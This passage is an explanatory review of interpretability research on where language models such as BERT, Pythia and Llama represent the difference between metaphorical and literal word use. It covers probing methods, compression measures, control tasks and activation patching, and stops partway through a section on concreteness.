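# Where language models represent metaphor: what probes and activation studies show

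## Metaphor, model layers and how probing works

A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, as when prices climb, a welcome is warm, or a lawyer demolishes a claim. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, handle metaphors fairly well, and since about 2021 a small line of research has studied how they do so internally. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and look for where that activity differs between metaphorical and literal uses of a word. Some find the distinction halfway through the network, others close to the input or in the words that follow the metaphor. They also disagree about whether they have located metaphor itself or something that tends to accompany it. Much of the disagreement stems from how linguists decide that a word is metaphorical and how researchers read information out of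 a network.

### How linguists identify metaphor

Much of this research starts from conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson set out in *Metaphors We Live By*. They argue that metaphor is primarily a feature of thought rather than language, and that people understand one domain of experience, usually an abstract one, through another that is usually more concrete. *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) illustrates the theory with the sentence "We won the argument". The sentence applies "won", a verb from the domain of war, to an argument, so war is the source domain and argument is the target domain. In "The Allies won the war", the same verb is literal. The two sentences differ in metaphoricity, which is the metaphorical rather than literal use of a word.

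Hardly anyone notices the metaphor in "We won the argument", because the figurative sense of "won" is ordinary English. Linguists call such a metaphor conventional. A novel metaphor is one coined for the occasion, such as "The bear is a whale", which *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) condenses from a longer comparison.

The theory is about a relation between domains, not just a difference between two uses of a word. A model could sort metaphorical uses of "won" from literal ones without relating argument to war, so an experiment that shows only that the model can sort them does not show that it relates the two domains.

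The theory also doesn't give an annotator a way to decide whether a particular word is metaphorical. *MIP* (Pragglejaz Group, 2007) sets out the metaphor identification procedure for this purpose. The annotator reads the whole text, divides it into lexical units (roughly, words), and works out what each unit means in context. She then considers whether the unit has a more basic meaning in other present-day contexts, where "basic" tends to mean more concrete or closer to the body. If the contextual meaning contrasts with the basic one, and a reader can understand it by comparison with the basic one, she marks the word as metaphorical. In "We won the argument", the contextual meaning of "won" is getting the better of someone in a discussion, and a more basic meaning is defeating an enemy. The two meanings contrast and the comparison is easy to see, so she marks "won" as metaphorical.

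The annotation that Aghazadeh and colleagues worked with defines metaphor broadly. In the sentence "He finds it hard to communicate with people", it treats "finds" as metaphorical, presumably because the word's basic meaning involves coming upon an object. *Metaphor in usage*, an analysis of British texts by register, puts the share of metaphor-related words at 18.5% in academic writing, 16.4% in news, 11.7% in fiction and 7.7% in conversation. Most of the metaphors in the experiments are therefore everyday words, and very few would strike a reader as figurative.

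Three annotated collections recur in the studies:

- VUA, the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, for which Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010), in *VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus*, annotated excerpts from the British National Corpus in four registers of about 50,000 words each. Researchers use one version that covers only verbs and another that also covers nouns, adjectives and adverbs.
- TroFi, by Julia Birke and Anoop Sarkar, which contains literal and nonliteral uses of 51 English verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, such as locals who "absorbed a lot of losses" against vitamins that the body has not absorbed.
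- LCC, by Michael Mohler and colleagues, which takes sentences from the web and from news in English, Spanish, Russian and Farsi, grades each expression from 0 (no metaphor) to 3 (clear metaphor), and also names the source and target domains.

Researchers often modify datasets before using them. Aghazadeh and colleagues, for instance, dropped the weak metaphors from LCC and balanced every dataset so that half of the examples were metaphorical. Balancing makes the results easy to interpret, since random guessing scores 50%, but it also gives the test sets several times the natural rate of metaphor.

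### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "metaphor" into "metaph" and "or". A model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the base version of BERT, an older Google model used in much of the early work, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT base, and each layer revises them. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Layer 0 is the starting vector, or embedding, before any layer has added information from the surrounding words.

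Inside a layer two things happen. An attention module brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector by itself. Neither replaces what was there before. Both add their output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, a layer amounts to a sum:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + MLP update

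*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, expands this formula back to the first layer. The hidden state at any layer then equals the embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, though later additions can make it hard to pick out. Information that is readable at layer 9 may therefore have come from an earlier layer, such as layer 4, which complicates every claim about "the layer where metaphor is".

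Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare layers across models by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 6 of the 12 in BERT base has a relative depth of 0.5.

The direction of a model's attention also affects where analysis can detect metaphor. BERT is an encoder model whose attention runs in both directions, so a word's hidden state can draw on the words before and after it. Llama is a decoder-only model that predicts the next token from the preceding ones, so a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In BERT, the hidden state of "won" can differ between "We won the argument" and "We won the war" because information from "argument" or "war" can reach it. In Llama, the hidden state of "won" is the same in both sentences at every layer because the text up to that point is identical, so no method can distinguish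 the metaphorical use from the literal one using that state. The hidden states can first differ at "argument" and "war".

The severity of this limitation depends on word order. Li and colleagues tested decoder-only models on adjectives, and rewrote pairs like "warm welcome" as "The welcome is warm". This puts the noun first, so the hidden state of "warm" can contain information about it. In English, a verb's object usually comes after the verb, too late to affect the verb's hidden state.

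### A probing experiment, step by step

The standard tool is the probe, a small predictor that a researcher trains on hidden states to test whether they contain some piece of information. To study metaphor, the researcher starts with a set of sentences, each with one word labelled metaphorical or literal. She runs every sentence through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the labelled word's hidden state after one layer, such as layer 6. If the word consists of several tokens, she combines their vectors into one. Each example is now a vector and a label, and the probe is not given the rest of the sentence.

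Next she trains the probe on most of these pairs. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and classifies the word by whether the total is positive or negative. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. More elaborate probes are small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. She then tests the probe on examples not used in training. Aghazadeh and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 20% for testing, and the remaining 10% as a development set, which researchers usually use to check a probe's settings.

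If the probe does well on the held-out examples, the hidden states at layer 6 contain something from which one can predict the label. To learn where in the network this holds, the researcher repeats the procedure for each layer with a fresh probe. The outcome is a curve over the layers, and most of the dispute about the location of metaphor is a dispute about the shape of such curves. (Some designs blend all layers into one input. Aghazadeh and colleagues did so for their overall accuracy figures, which for that reason say nothing about location.)

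### From accuracy to compression

A probe's accuracy, the percentage of held-out examples it classifies correctly, is the obvious score but a rather imprecise way to compare layers. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to recognise parts of speech in two layers of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. With one random starting point for the probe, layer 1 scored higher than layer 2, 97.48% to 97.31%. With another, layer 2 scored higher, 97.48% to 97.38%. Accuracy also hides how much work the probe had to do, since it can be the same for a layer where the probe needs a few dozen examples to learn the distinction and a layer where it needs thousands.

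Voita and Titov therefore recast the question as one about data transmission. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states are informative, a probe can guess most of the labels, and Alice needs to send little beyond corrections. An efficient code uses −log₂(p) bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. A label at probability 0.5 takes one bit, the same as without the probe, and a label at 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. A confident mistake, in which the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, takes about 3.3 bits.

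Bob also needs the probe, so the code length has to account for getting it to him. In the online code, the version of the method that metaphor researchers adopted, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block, 0.1% of the data, uncompressed and without a probe. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, which brings the total to 0.2% of the data. They retrain after each block until a probe trained on half the labels encodes the other half. The code length is the sum over all the blocks. It is shorter for layers from which the probe learns quickly, because the labels can be compressed from an earlier stage.

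To make the result readable, researchers divide the price without help by the price with help:

compression = N · log₂(K) / code length

Here N is the number of labels and K is the number of classes. With 1,000 balanced yes/no labels, K is 2 and log₂(2) is 1, so the labels take 1,000 bits to encode without the hidden states. If the online code takes 540 bits with a layer's hidden states, the compression is 1,000/540, or 1.85. That is an average of 0.54 bits per label, which a probe would achieve if it gave the correct label a probability of about 0.69 every time. The average includes the early blocks, when the probe had seen very few labels. A compression of 1 means that the hidden states didn't help, and a probe that is often confidently wrong can fall below 1. Aghazadeh and colleagues' best result for BERT on the English part of LCC was also 1.85, at one of the middle layers.

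The measure is more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov repeated their experiments with different random starting points and ten different probe designs, the code lengths hardly changed. But the measure does not make datasets comparable, because the early blocks take more bits per label to encode, and a larger dataset spreads those extra bits over more labels. The training part of the balanced English LCC set has 28,096 examples, while TroFi's has 3,838. Some of the gap between two datasets may therefore be due to size, though the curve over layers within one dataset is still informative.

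### Two controls

A probe's high score may come more from the probe or the data than from the model. One check is to repeat the experiment on a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but random weights and has never seen any text. It still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words in the dataset are usually labelled "metaphorical". On English LCC, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Aghazadeh and colleagues reached 74.86% with a random BERT. They suspect that biases in the annotation are partly responsible. Whatever the cause, 75% accuracy on this dataset is not by itself evidence that training taught a model anything about metaphor; only the margin over the random model is. The random BERT's compression was just 1.05, which indicates that the labels were hard to extract from its vectors despite the probe's accuracy.

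In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control that tests the probe itself. They replace the true labels with random ones, giving each word in the vocabulary a single label that it keeps in every sentence. In a metaphor dataset, a coin flip might label "won" metaphorical and "spider" literal wherever they occur. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

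Hewitt and Liang tested probes on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers raised a similar problem. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to decode from layer 1. The same objection applies to claims that metaphor "peaks" at some layer when they rest on small differences in accuracy.

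Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving every word one fixed label removes all ambiguity, which makes the task trivial and unlike language. This objection is especially strong for metaphor, because the same word can be metaphorical in one context and literal in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model. This suggests that control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's ability to memorise, and that selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe.

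Both controls also miss a problem that is more serious for metaphor than for parts of speech. If the metaphorical examples in a dataset contain more abstract nouns than the literal ones, a probe that detects only abstractness could pass both tests. A trained model may well encode how abstract a noun is, but a random model will not, and arbitrary labels do not track abstractness.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

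Even a perfect probing result shows only that information can be read from the hidden states, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by interventions that change the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

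One such intervention is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Li and colleagues give the model four labelled example sentences, followed by a fifth for it to label as literal or metaphoric. The fifth sentence is "The skin is dry" in one version and "The wit is dry" in the other. They run the "wit" version and save all its hidden states. Then they run the "skin" version repeatedly, each time overwriting one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its counterpart from the "wit" run. They record how far each change shifts the model's preference from "literal" towards "metaphoric". A large shift shows that the overwritten state carries information the answer depends on. If there is no shift, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold the same information in several places and the untouched copies can make up for the overwritten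 one.

Steering shifts the hidden states in a chosen direction and does not need a second sentence to copy from. The usual method subtracts the average hidden state for literal examples from the average for metaphorical ones, then adds the difference while the model is running. A more elaborate method, distributed alignment search, learns a small subspace of the hidden states and replaces only that part. If steering makes the output more metaphorical, the direction has a causal influence on the output. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding more than that, because the added vector may disturb several features at once and produce its effect through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

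The patching experiment uses examples to instruct the model to classify sentences as literal or metaphoric. If patching changes the model's answer, that is good evidence that the model uses the patched information for classifying. A separate experiment is needed to test whether the model also uses this information when it simply continues a text that describes someone's wit as dry.

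## The view that middle layers hold the distinction

The oldest systematic answer to where metaphoricity is readable in a language model is about halfway through the network. Aghazadeh and colleagues predicted this before they ran their probes. Recognising the metaphor in "We won the argument" takes both the basic meaning of "won" and the topic of the sentence. They argued that in the late layers, context dominates a word's hidden state and makes its basic meaning hard to retrieve. In the early layers, the topic should be hard to retrieve because it has to come from the surrounding words. They therefore expected the middle layers to be the best place to compare the two.

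### The peak in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

They tested the prediction on three encoder models, BERT base and its successors RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. RoBERTa was trained on much more text than BERT, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that another network has swapped in. The overall accuracy comes from an edge probe, a small classifier that receives only the hidden states of the labelled word or phrase. The compression comes from the online code, run on each layer separately. The table lists the accuracy first, then the highest compression of any single layer.

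| Dataset | Random BERT | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (English) | 74.86%; 1.05 | 88.25%; 1.85 (layer 6) | 88.06%; 1.96 (layer 5) | 89.30%; 2.05 (layer 5) |
| VUA, all word classes | 65.92%; 1.03 | 80.32%; 1.43 (layer 5) | 81.72%; 1.48 (layer 6) | 83.03%; 1.51 (layer 4) |
| VUA, verbs only | 65.97%; 1.04 | 78.29%; 1.28 (layer 9) | 78.88%; 1.34 (layer 5) | 79.96%; 1.31 (layer 4) |
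| TroFi | 67.34%; 1.01 | 68.58%; 1.07 (layer 4) | 68.46%; 1.09 (layer 6) | 68.07%; 1.08 (layer 3) |

Eleven of the twelve best layers lie between layer 3 and layer 6. Compression rises over the first three to six layers, depending on the dataset, and mostly falls after that. Layers 3 to 6 are at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.5, so "middle" here means the second quarter of the network. Earlier probing of BERT had put the best layers for a range of linguistic tasks between 4 and 9, and Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that a model can resolve metaphor earlier than some fairly basic properties of language.

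The random model's compression does not exceed 1.05 at any layer on any dataset, so the peaks must come from training and not from the architecture. BERT's accuracy is higher than the random model's by 13.4 points on LCC, 14.4 on VUA with all word classes and 12.3 on VUA verbs.

On TroFi, the margin is only 1.2 points, or about 14 of the 1,096 test examples. A probe can presumably classify many examples correctly just by learning which of the 51 verbs are usually nonliteral, and BERT's training adds almost nothing to that. Compression is also similar, at 1.07 for BERT and 1.01 for the random model, so the best layers on TroFi deserve little weight. The support for this view comes from the other three datasets, where eight of the nine best layers are 4, 5 or 6.

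The ninth peak, BERT's on VUA verbs, is at layer 9, well past the middle. RoBERTa's compression also rises again in its last layers on TroFi and VUA verbs, although not above its earlier peak. Both exceptions occur on datasets that contain only verbs, and Aghazadeh and colleagues don't explain them. RoBERTa and ELECTRA peak at layers 5 and 4 on the same VUA verbs, so the exceptions can't be explained by a general need for more layers to take in a verb's subject and object, on which its metaphoricity may depend.

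They suggest that the peak itself occurs in the middle layers because a model can contrast the source and target domains there. This fits the results of separate probes on LCC, in which the source domain was most readable in layers 2 to 6, while information about the target domain generally increased towards the top.

### Transfer between languages

Aghazadeh and colleagues trained probes in one language and tested them in another to check whether the probes had learned anything beyond the labelling conventions of a single dataset. They used XLM-R, a multilingual encoder model that represents similar words and sentences from different languages by similar vectors, and all four languages of LCC, each cut to 12,238 training examples. If a probe works in a language it was not trained on, XLM-R must represent metaphorical uses in the two languages in a similar way, at least in some respect that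 the probe can use. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the result for a randomly initialised XLM-R in brackets.

| Tested on | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Farsi | Trained on Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.14 (65.37) | 79.31 (52.71) | 77.59 (50.22) | 80.51 (52.40) |
| Spanish | 79.40 (53.17) | 84.59 (66.09) | 76.70 (50.32) | 79.68 (53.32) |
| Farsi | 75.70 (50.07) | 75.29 (52.65) | 81.04 (65.91) | 77.14 (50.36) |
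| Russian | 83.92 (53.25) | 80.54 (51.48) | 76.61 (51.05) | 88.36 (67.98) |

A probe trained on Russian classifies 80.51% of the English examples correctly, less than five points below a probe trained on English. The random model's accuracy falls much further, from 65–68% within one language to 50–53% across languages, which is close to guessing. What it had learned about particular words did not help with words in another language. The trained model's lead is therefore larger across languages (23 to 31 points) than within one (15 to 20 points). Aghazadeh and colleagues read this as confirmation that XLM-R acquired knowledge of metaphor in training and that this knowledge transfers between languages.

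The paper gives several reasons why a probe trained on one language might work on another. XLM-R builds representations that languages share, and languages also share many metaphors, such as calling an idea a "tool" in English, an *instrumento* in Spanish and an *инструмент* in Russian. The third reason is that the makers of LCC kept the source and target domains fairly similar across the four languages, so a probe might partly be recognising familiar subject matter. Russian is the best language to train on for each of the other three, and its mix of target domains is almost the closest to the rest, though it also has the second-largest share of XLM-R's training text, after English. But the English examples have considerably different targets from the others, with many about guns and gun control, and the probe trained on English still reaches 83.92% on Russian. Overlap in targets can therefore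 hardly be the whole explanation. Overlap in source domains is harder to rule out, since these are fairly similar across all four languages.

The experiment is good evidence that the probes learned more than a list of words. It does not show whether the middle layers hold the distinction, because the edge probe combines all the layers. The result also depends on consistent annotation, and probes transferred much worse between English datasets annotated under different guidelines.

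Later work on transfer between languages is mixed. Berger (2025), in *Transfer-Learning German Metaphors Inspired by Second Language Acquisition*, starts from earlier findings that bilingual representations in transformer models lack the deep semantic knowledge needed to transfer metaphor prediction. Adjusting the context around the input examples to make them easier to read raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 13% in German. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), however, found transfer when they steered four multilingual language models. A direction estimated from figurative and literal text in one language also influenced what the models generated in others.

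### Why the last layer is not the best one

BERT large, which has 24 layers, also did best near the middle in an earlier experiment. Mao, Lin and Guerin (2021) ran it to choose which layer to use in a metaphor detector, and reported it in *Combining Pre-trained Word Embeddings and Linguistic Features for Sequential Metaphor Identification*. They froze BERT's weights, trained the same detector on each layer in turn, and scored it on VUA. Layers 9 to 11 gave strong results, with layer 10 the best, while layers 1 to 4 and 21 to 24 gave weak ones. Layer 10 is at a relative depth of 0.42, the same as layer 5 of 12, where BERT base peaked on VUA with all word classes.

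Their detector was much more powerful than an edge probe. It read the hidden states of the whole sentence and could combine neighbouring words, so it didn't need the metaphorical word's own BERT vector to contain the context already. The middle layers still worked best, which is some evidence that they hold the distinction. But when Mao and colleagues also gave the detector word vectors from ELMo and from an older method called GloVe, layer 17 worked best. The most useful layer therefore depends partly on what other information the detector has.

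To find out what makes a layer useful, they measured how far each layer separates two uses of the same word. They found 1,516 words in VUA's training set that occur both metaphorically and literally, and picked one sentence of each kind for every word. For "wash", the literal sentence was "I'm supposed to wash up aren't I" and the metaphorical one "Do we really wash down a good meal with claret?" They then computed the cosine similarity of the word's two hidden states *u* and *v*:

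cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A low average over all 1,516 pairs means that the layer gives the metaphorical and literal uses very different vectors. Mao and colleagues expected such layers to be good for detecting metaphor.

In the lower half of the network (layers 1 to 12), similarity and detection performance had a correlation of −0.96, so the detector generally did better at layers where the two uses were further apart. The correlation weakened to −0.51 over layers 13 to 24. Layer 24 had the lowest similarity but was among the layers where detection was weak.

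Mao and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which includes guessing hidden words. The layers closest to the output specialise in that task, while the middle layers combine general features of language with task-specific ones. This is plausible, but cosine similarity also registers every difference between two vectors, whatever its cause. The two "wash" sentences differ in grammar, topic and register as well as in metaphoricity, so a layer that takes in more context will make the vectors less similar for all these reasons. A metaphor detector needs a difference that recurs from word to word. The comparison would have been more informative with pairs of literal uses as a control, since their vectors might well become less similar in the last layer too. Without that control, the low similarity at layer 24 doesn't show that metaphor separates the vectors, and the strong correlation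 in the lower half may partly arise because both quantities change with depth.

### Figures of speech in decoder-only models

All the evidence above comes from encoder models. Arici, Putelli and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Trajectories of Figurative Language for Pre-Trained Language Models*, extended the layer-by-layer method to Pythia, a family of decoder-only models whose developers released snapshots saved throughout training. They probed seven models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for metaphor, hyperbole (exaggeration), oxymoron (a contradiction in terms, such as "screaming silence") and pleonasm (a redundant expression). For metaphor, they used 1,600 sentences from Aghazadeh and colleagues' version of LCC, about half of them metaphorical.

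Their probe's task was slightly different. It used the average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence to classify whether the sentence contained the figure. The average includes the words after the metaphor, so the one-directional attention of a decoder-only model is less of a limitation. The results for metaphor in the fully trained models were as follows.

| Model | Layers | Best layer (relative depth) | Compression, best layer | Compression, last layer |
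|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 6 (1.00) | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 31M | 6 | 2 (0.33) | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| 70M | 6 | 4 (0.67) | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| 160M | 12 | 9 (0.75) | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| 410M | 24 | 15 (0.63) | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 11 (0.46) | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 17 (0.53) | 1.61 | 1.53 |

These compression values are probably not on the same scale as the earlier ones. Uninformative hidden states should give a value of about 1, but an untrained Pythia model already scored 1.46 on pleonasm. The likely cause is that the code length is in natural-logarithm units while the numerator of the formula is in bits. Pure guessing would then give 1/ln 2, or 1.44, for two equally common classes, and 1.46 for the slightly unequal classes of the pleonasm data. Aghazadeh and colleagues state that they switched to base-two logarithms, but Arici and colleagues don't mention doing so. If the units are mixed,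 the best value for metaphor, 1.61, would be about 1.12 with both quantities in bits.

So the probes did not extract much about metaphor from any layer. Arici and colleagues call metaphor difficult for these models, and neither a search through 100 further probe settings nor four times as much training data helped. The averaging does not seem to be the cause either, since a probe that used only the metaphorical words in the 410M model did about as well.

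The advantage of the best layer is also small in the three largest Pythia models, at 0.03 to 0.08. BERT and RoBERTa, which Arici and colleagues tested on the same sentences, show the same flat pattern, with 1.57 at the best layer and 1.55 at the last for BERT, and 1.60 and 1.56 for RoBERTa. Still, the best layers of the three Pythia models all lie near the middle, at relative depths between 0.46 and 0.63.

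One layer will always score highest, even if no layer holds the distinction. *Understanding Semantics in Neural Language Models via Learning Trajectories* (Gjinika, 2025), a companion paper by one of the same researchers, lists the best layers of the 24-layer 410M model as 14 for hyperbole, 15 for metaphor and 12 for both oxymoron and pleonasm. Pleonasm therefore peaks in the exact middle of the network, although no layer of that model detects it appreciably better than an untrained model does. A best layer near the middle is weak evidence for this view unless it scores clearly higher than the other layers.

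Compression for oxymoron peaks in the middle layers. In the 1.4B model it was 7.48 at layer 11 and 4.33 at the last layer, and in the 160M model it was 4.99 at layer 6 and 1.63 at the last. But the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Arici and colleagues took the sentences with an oxymoron from an existing collection and asked GPT-4 to write the ones without, using the same words literally. When the probe was given only the oxymoron itself, compression in the last layer of the 410M model fell from 4.09 to 1.85, which is surprising if it had been detecting the contradiction between the words. Arici and colleagues suggest that the marked spans may be inaccurate, or that the model spreads the relevant information over the whole sentence.

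The training snapshots give the middle-layer view more support. Most of the models learned what they would about metaphor within the first 10 billion of roughly 300 billion training tokens. A tenth of the way through training, the last layer of the 160M model was as informative about metaphor as its best layer, with both scoring 1.58. By the end, the best layer was still at 1.57, but the last had dropped to 1.41, which is no better than guessing if the reading of the units above is correct. Arici and colleagues observed an even larger drop for oxymoron. They argue that the last layer becomes increasingly specialized in predicting the next token, while the intermediate layers keep the semantic information. Mao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the top of BERT, and the snapshots now show the change during training. In the models from 410M upwards, though, the last layer lost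 very little, so there is less of a drop to explain.

Research on newer decoder-only models does not settle how early the distinction appears. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a wavelet-based measure called conditional scale entropy to compare 25 controlled pairs of metaphorical and literal examples in five models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and GPT-oss. In every model, the measure differed reliably between the two uses only in the first two-thirds of the network. That rules out the final layers, but the range includes the first few layers as well as the middle.

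## The view that early layers separate the uses by concreteness

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found that models separate literal and figurative uses of a noun by concreteness from as early as layer 2, well before the middle layers in which Aghazadeh and colleagues found metaphoricity most readable. Concreteness is the degree to which a word denotes something that people can perceive with their senses. For example, "window" is less concrete in "window of opportunity", where it means a stretch of time, than in "he broke the window". If a model's hidden states yield a lower estimate of concreteness for the figurative use, the model has separated the two uses, and researchers can see this without training a probe on metaphor.

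They tested four decoder-only models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. They studied figurative language in general, including idioms and metonymy as well as metaphor. Metonymy uses the name of one thing for something connected with it, as when someone says "the church" joined a movement and means its members.

### Estimating concreteness at each layer

The concreteness ratings come from a collection by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues, in which more than 4,000 people rated about 40,000 English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The raters saw each word without a sentence, so "window" has a single rating for all its uses. Ghosh and Jiang took 25,000 Wikipedia sentences containing 15,853 different nouns from across the scale.

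In "The chain of events", the words that make "chain" figurative come too late to affect its hidden state in a decoder-only model. Ghosh and Jiang therefore gave the model the whole sentence, then asked it to rate how concrete the noun is in that sentence from 1 to 5. They saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can draw on everything before it. For each layer, they trained a regressor, a probe that outputs a number, to predict the noun's static rating from this hidden state. They also ran a version of the prompt without the sentence, and recorded the number that the model itself wrote in reply. The table shows the correlation of each estimate with the human ratings.

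| Model | Regressor, with sentence | Regressor, word alone | Model's answer, with sentence | Model's answer, word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The regressor's 0.98 is probably inflated. More than a third of the sentences share their noun with another sentence, and when the prompt leaves out the sentence, two prompts about the same noun are identical. Ghosh and Jiang don't mention keeping the test nouns out of the training data, so some test prompts had probably appeared in training. The regressor is also a network with three hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang found that powerful probes of this kind are good at memorising words.

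People also rate a word's concreteness differently in context, so the lower correlation when the sentence is included is not a fault. In *CONcreTEXT norms*, Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023) collected ratings for 118 English words in 544 sentences. The words' average ratings across their sentences correlated at 0.88 with Brysbaert's ratings of isolated words. Even a perfect estimate of concreteness in context would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the isolated-word ratings.

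Without the sentence, the correlation stayed high at every layer. With the sentence, it peaked in the early layers and then gradually declined. Ghosh and Jiang conclude that early layers represent the concreteness of the word itself, while later layers increasingly adjust it to the sentence. After this decline, however, the correlation rose again in the last layers of all four models, most of all in Gemma2-9B, and was between 0.86 and 0.92 at the final layer.

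### The same noun in two sentences

The main experiment compares literal and figurative uses. Ghosh and Jiang chose 600 nouns with ratings above 4.5 and had GPT-5.1 write two sentences for each, one with a concrete use and one with a less concrete, figurative use. For "roof", the literal sentence was "The roof was damaged during the storm and needed repairs", and in the figurative one a new policy "put a roof on employee salaries". Two annotators accepted all 600 literal sentences and 572 of the figurative ones. After removing 14 in which the noun merely had another abstract sense, like "root" in "square root", Ghosh and Jiang kept 500 pairs.

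They applied the regressors, trained only on the Wikipedia sentences, to both sets. For each set and each layer ℓ they computed the mean deviation from the static rating:

δ(ℓ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [C_pred,i(ℓ) − C_static,i]

Here n is 500, C_pred is the regressor's estimate, and C_static is the human rating. A positive δ means that the regressor estimates the nouns to be more concrete, on average, than their human ratings, and a negative δ means less concrete. If a noun has a rating of 4.8 and the regressor estimates 4.9 for its literal sentence and 3.9 for its figurative one, the noun contributes +0.1 to the literal mean and −0.9 to the figurative mean.

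In Llama-3.1-8B, δ was positive for the literal sentences and negative for the figurative ones. The two curves separated at layer 2 and stayed apart through the last layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

The gap between the curves is better evidence than their signs. Regressors tend to pull extreme values towards the average, and all these nouns are near the top of the scale, so a negative δ could arise without any effect of figurative use. But both sets contain the same nouns, so the static ratings cancel out in the difference:

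δ_literal(ℓ) − δ_figurative(ℓ) = mean C_pred of literal sentences − mean C_pred of figurative sentences

A regressor that had memorised the nouns would give both sentences of a pair the same estimate, so memorisation can't explain the gap either. Some information about the sentence must have reached the last token by layer 2. The curves don't show how many of the 500 pairs have this gap, because a large drop for some nouns could mask the absence of a drop for others.

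Ghosh and Jiang repeated the experiment with verbs on Llama-3.1-8B, using pairs such as "He grasped the ball" and "He grasped the opportunity". The literal uses came out as more concrete at every layer, but the gap was smaller than for nouns and shrank further after the early layers. They attribute this to verb meanings shifting more subtly. The narrower spread of the verb ratings may also contribute. Their standard deviation is 0.76, against 1.01 for nouns, and a regressor trained on a narrower range of values will usually predict a narrower range. The result limits what concreteness can explain in the older probing studies, since TroFi and one version of VUA consist entirely of verbs.

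### What the regressor may be responding to

The two sentences in a pair can differ in everything except the noun. The literal sentence about the roof mentions a storm and repairs, while the figurative one mentions a policy, salaries and overpayment. A regressor that responded to the abstractness of these other words would produce a gap even if the model's representation of "roof" were the same in both sentences.

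The surrounding words carry a good deal of information about metaphor. In *Literal and Metaphorical Sense Identification through Concrete and Abstract Context* (2011), Turney, Neuman and colleagues compared sentences like "He shot down my plane" and "He shot down my argument". On their scale from 0 (concrete) to 1 (abstract), "plane" scores 0.36 and "argument" 0.65. Their classifier, which used only the abstractness of a word's context, reached 79% accuracy on 100 phrases such as "dark hair" and "dark comedy", and an F-score of 68.1% on TroFi verbs that were not in its training data.

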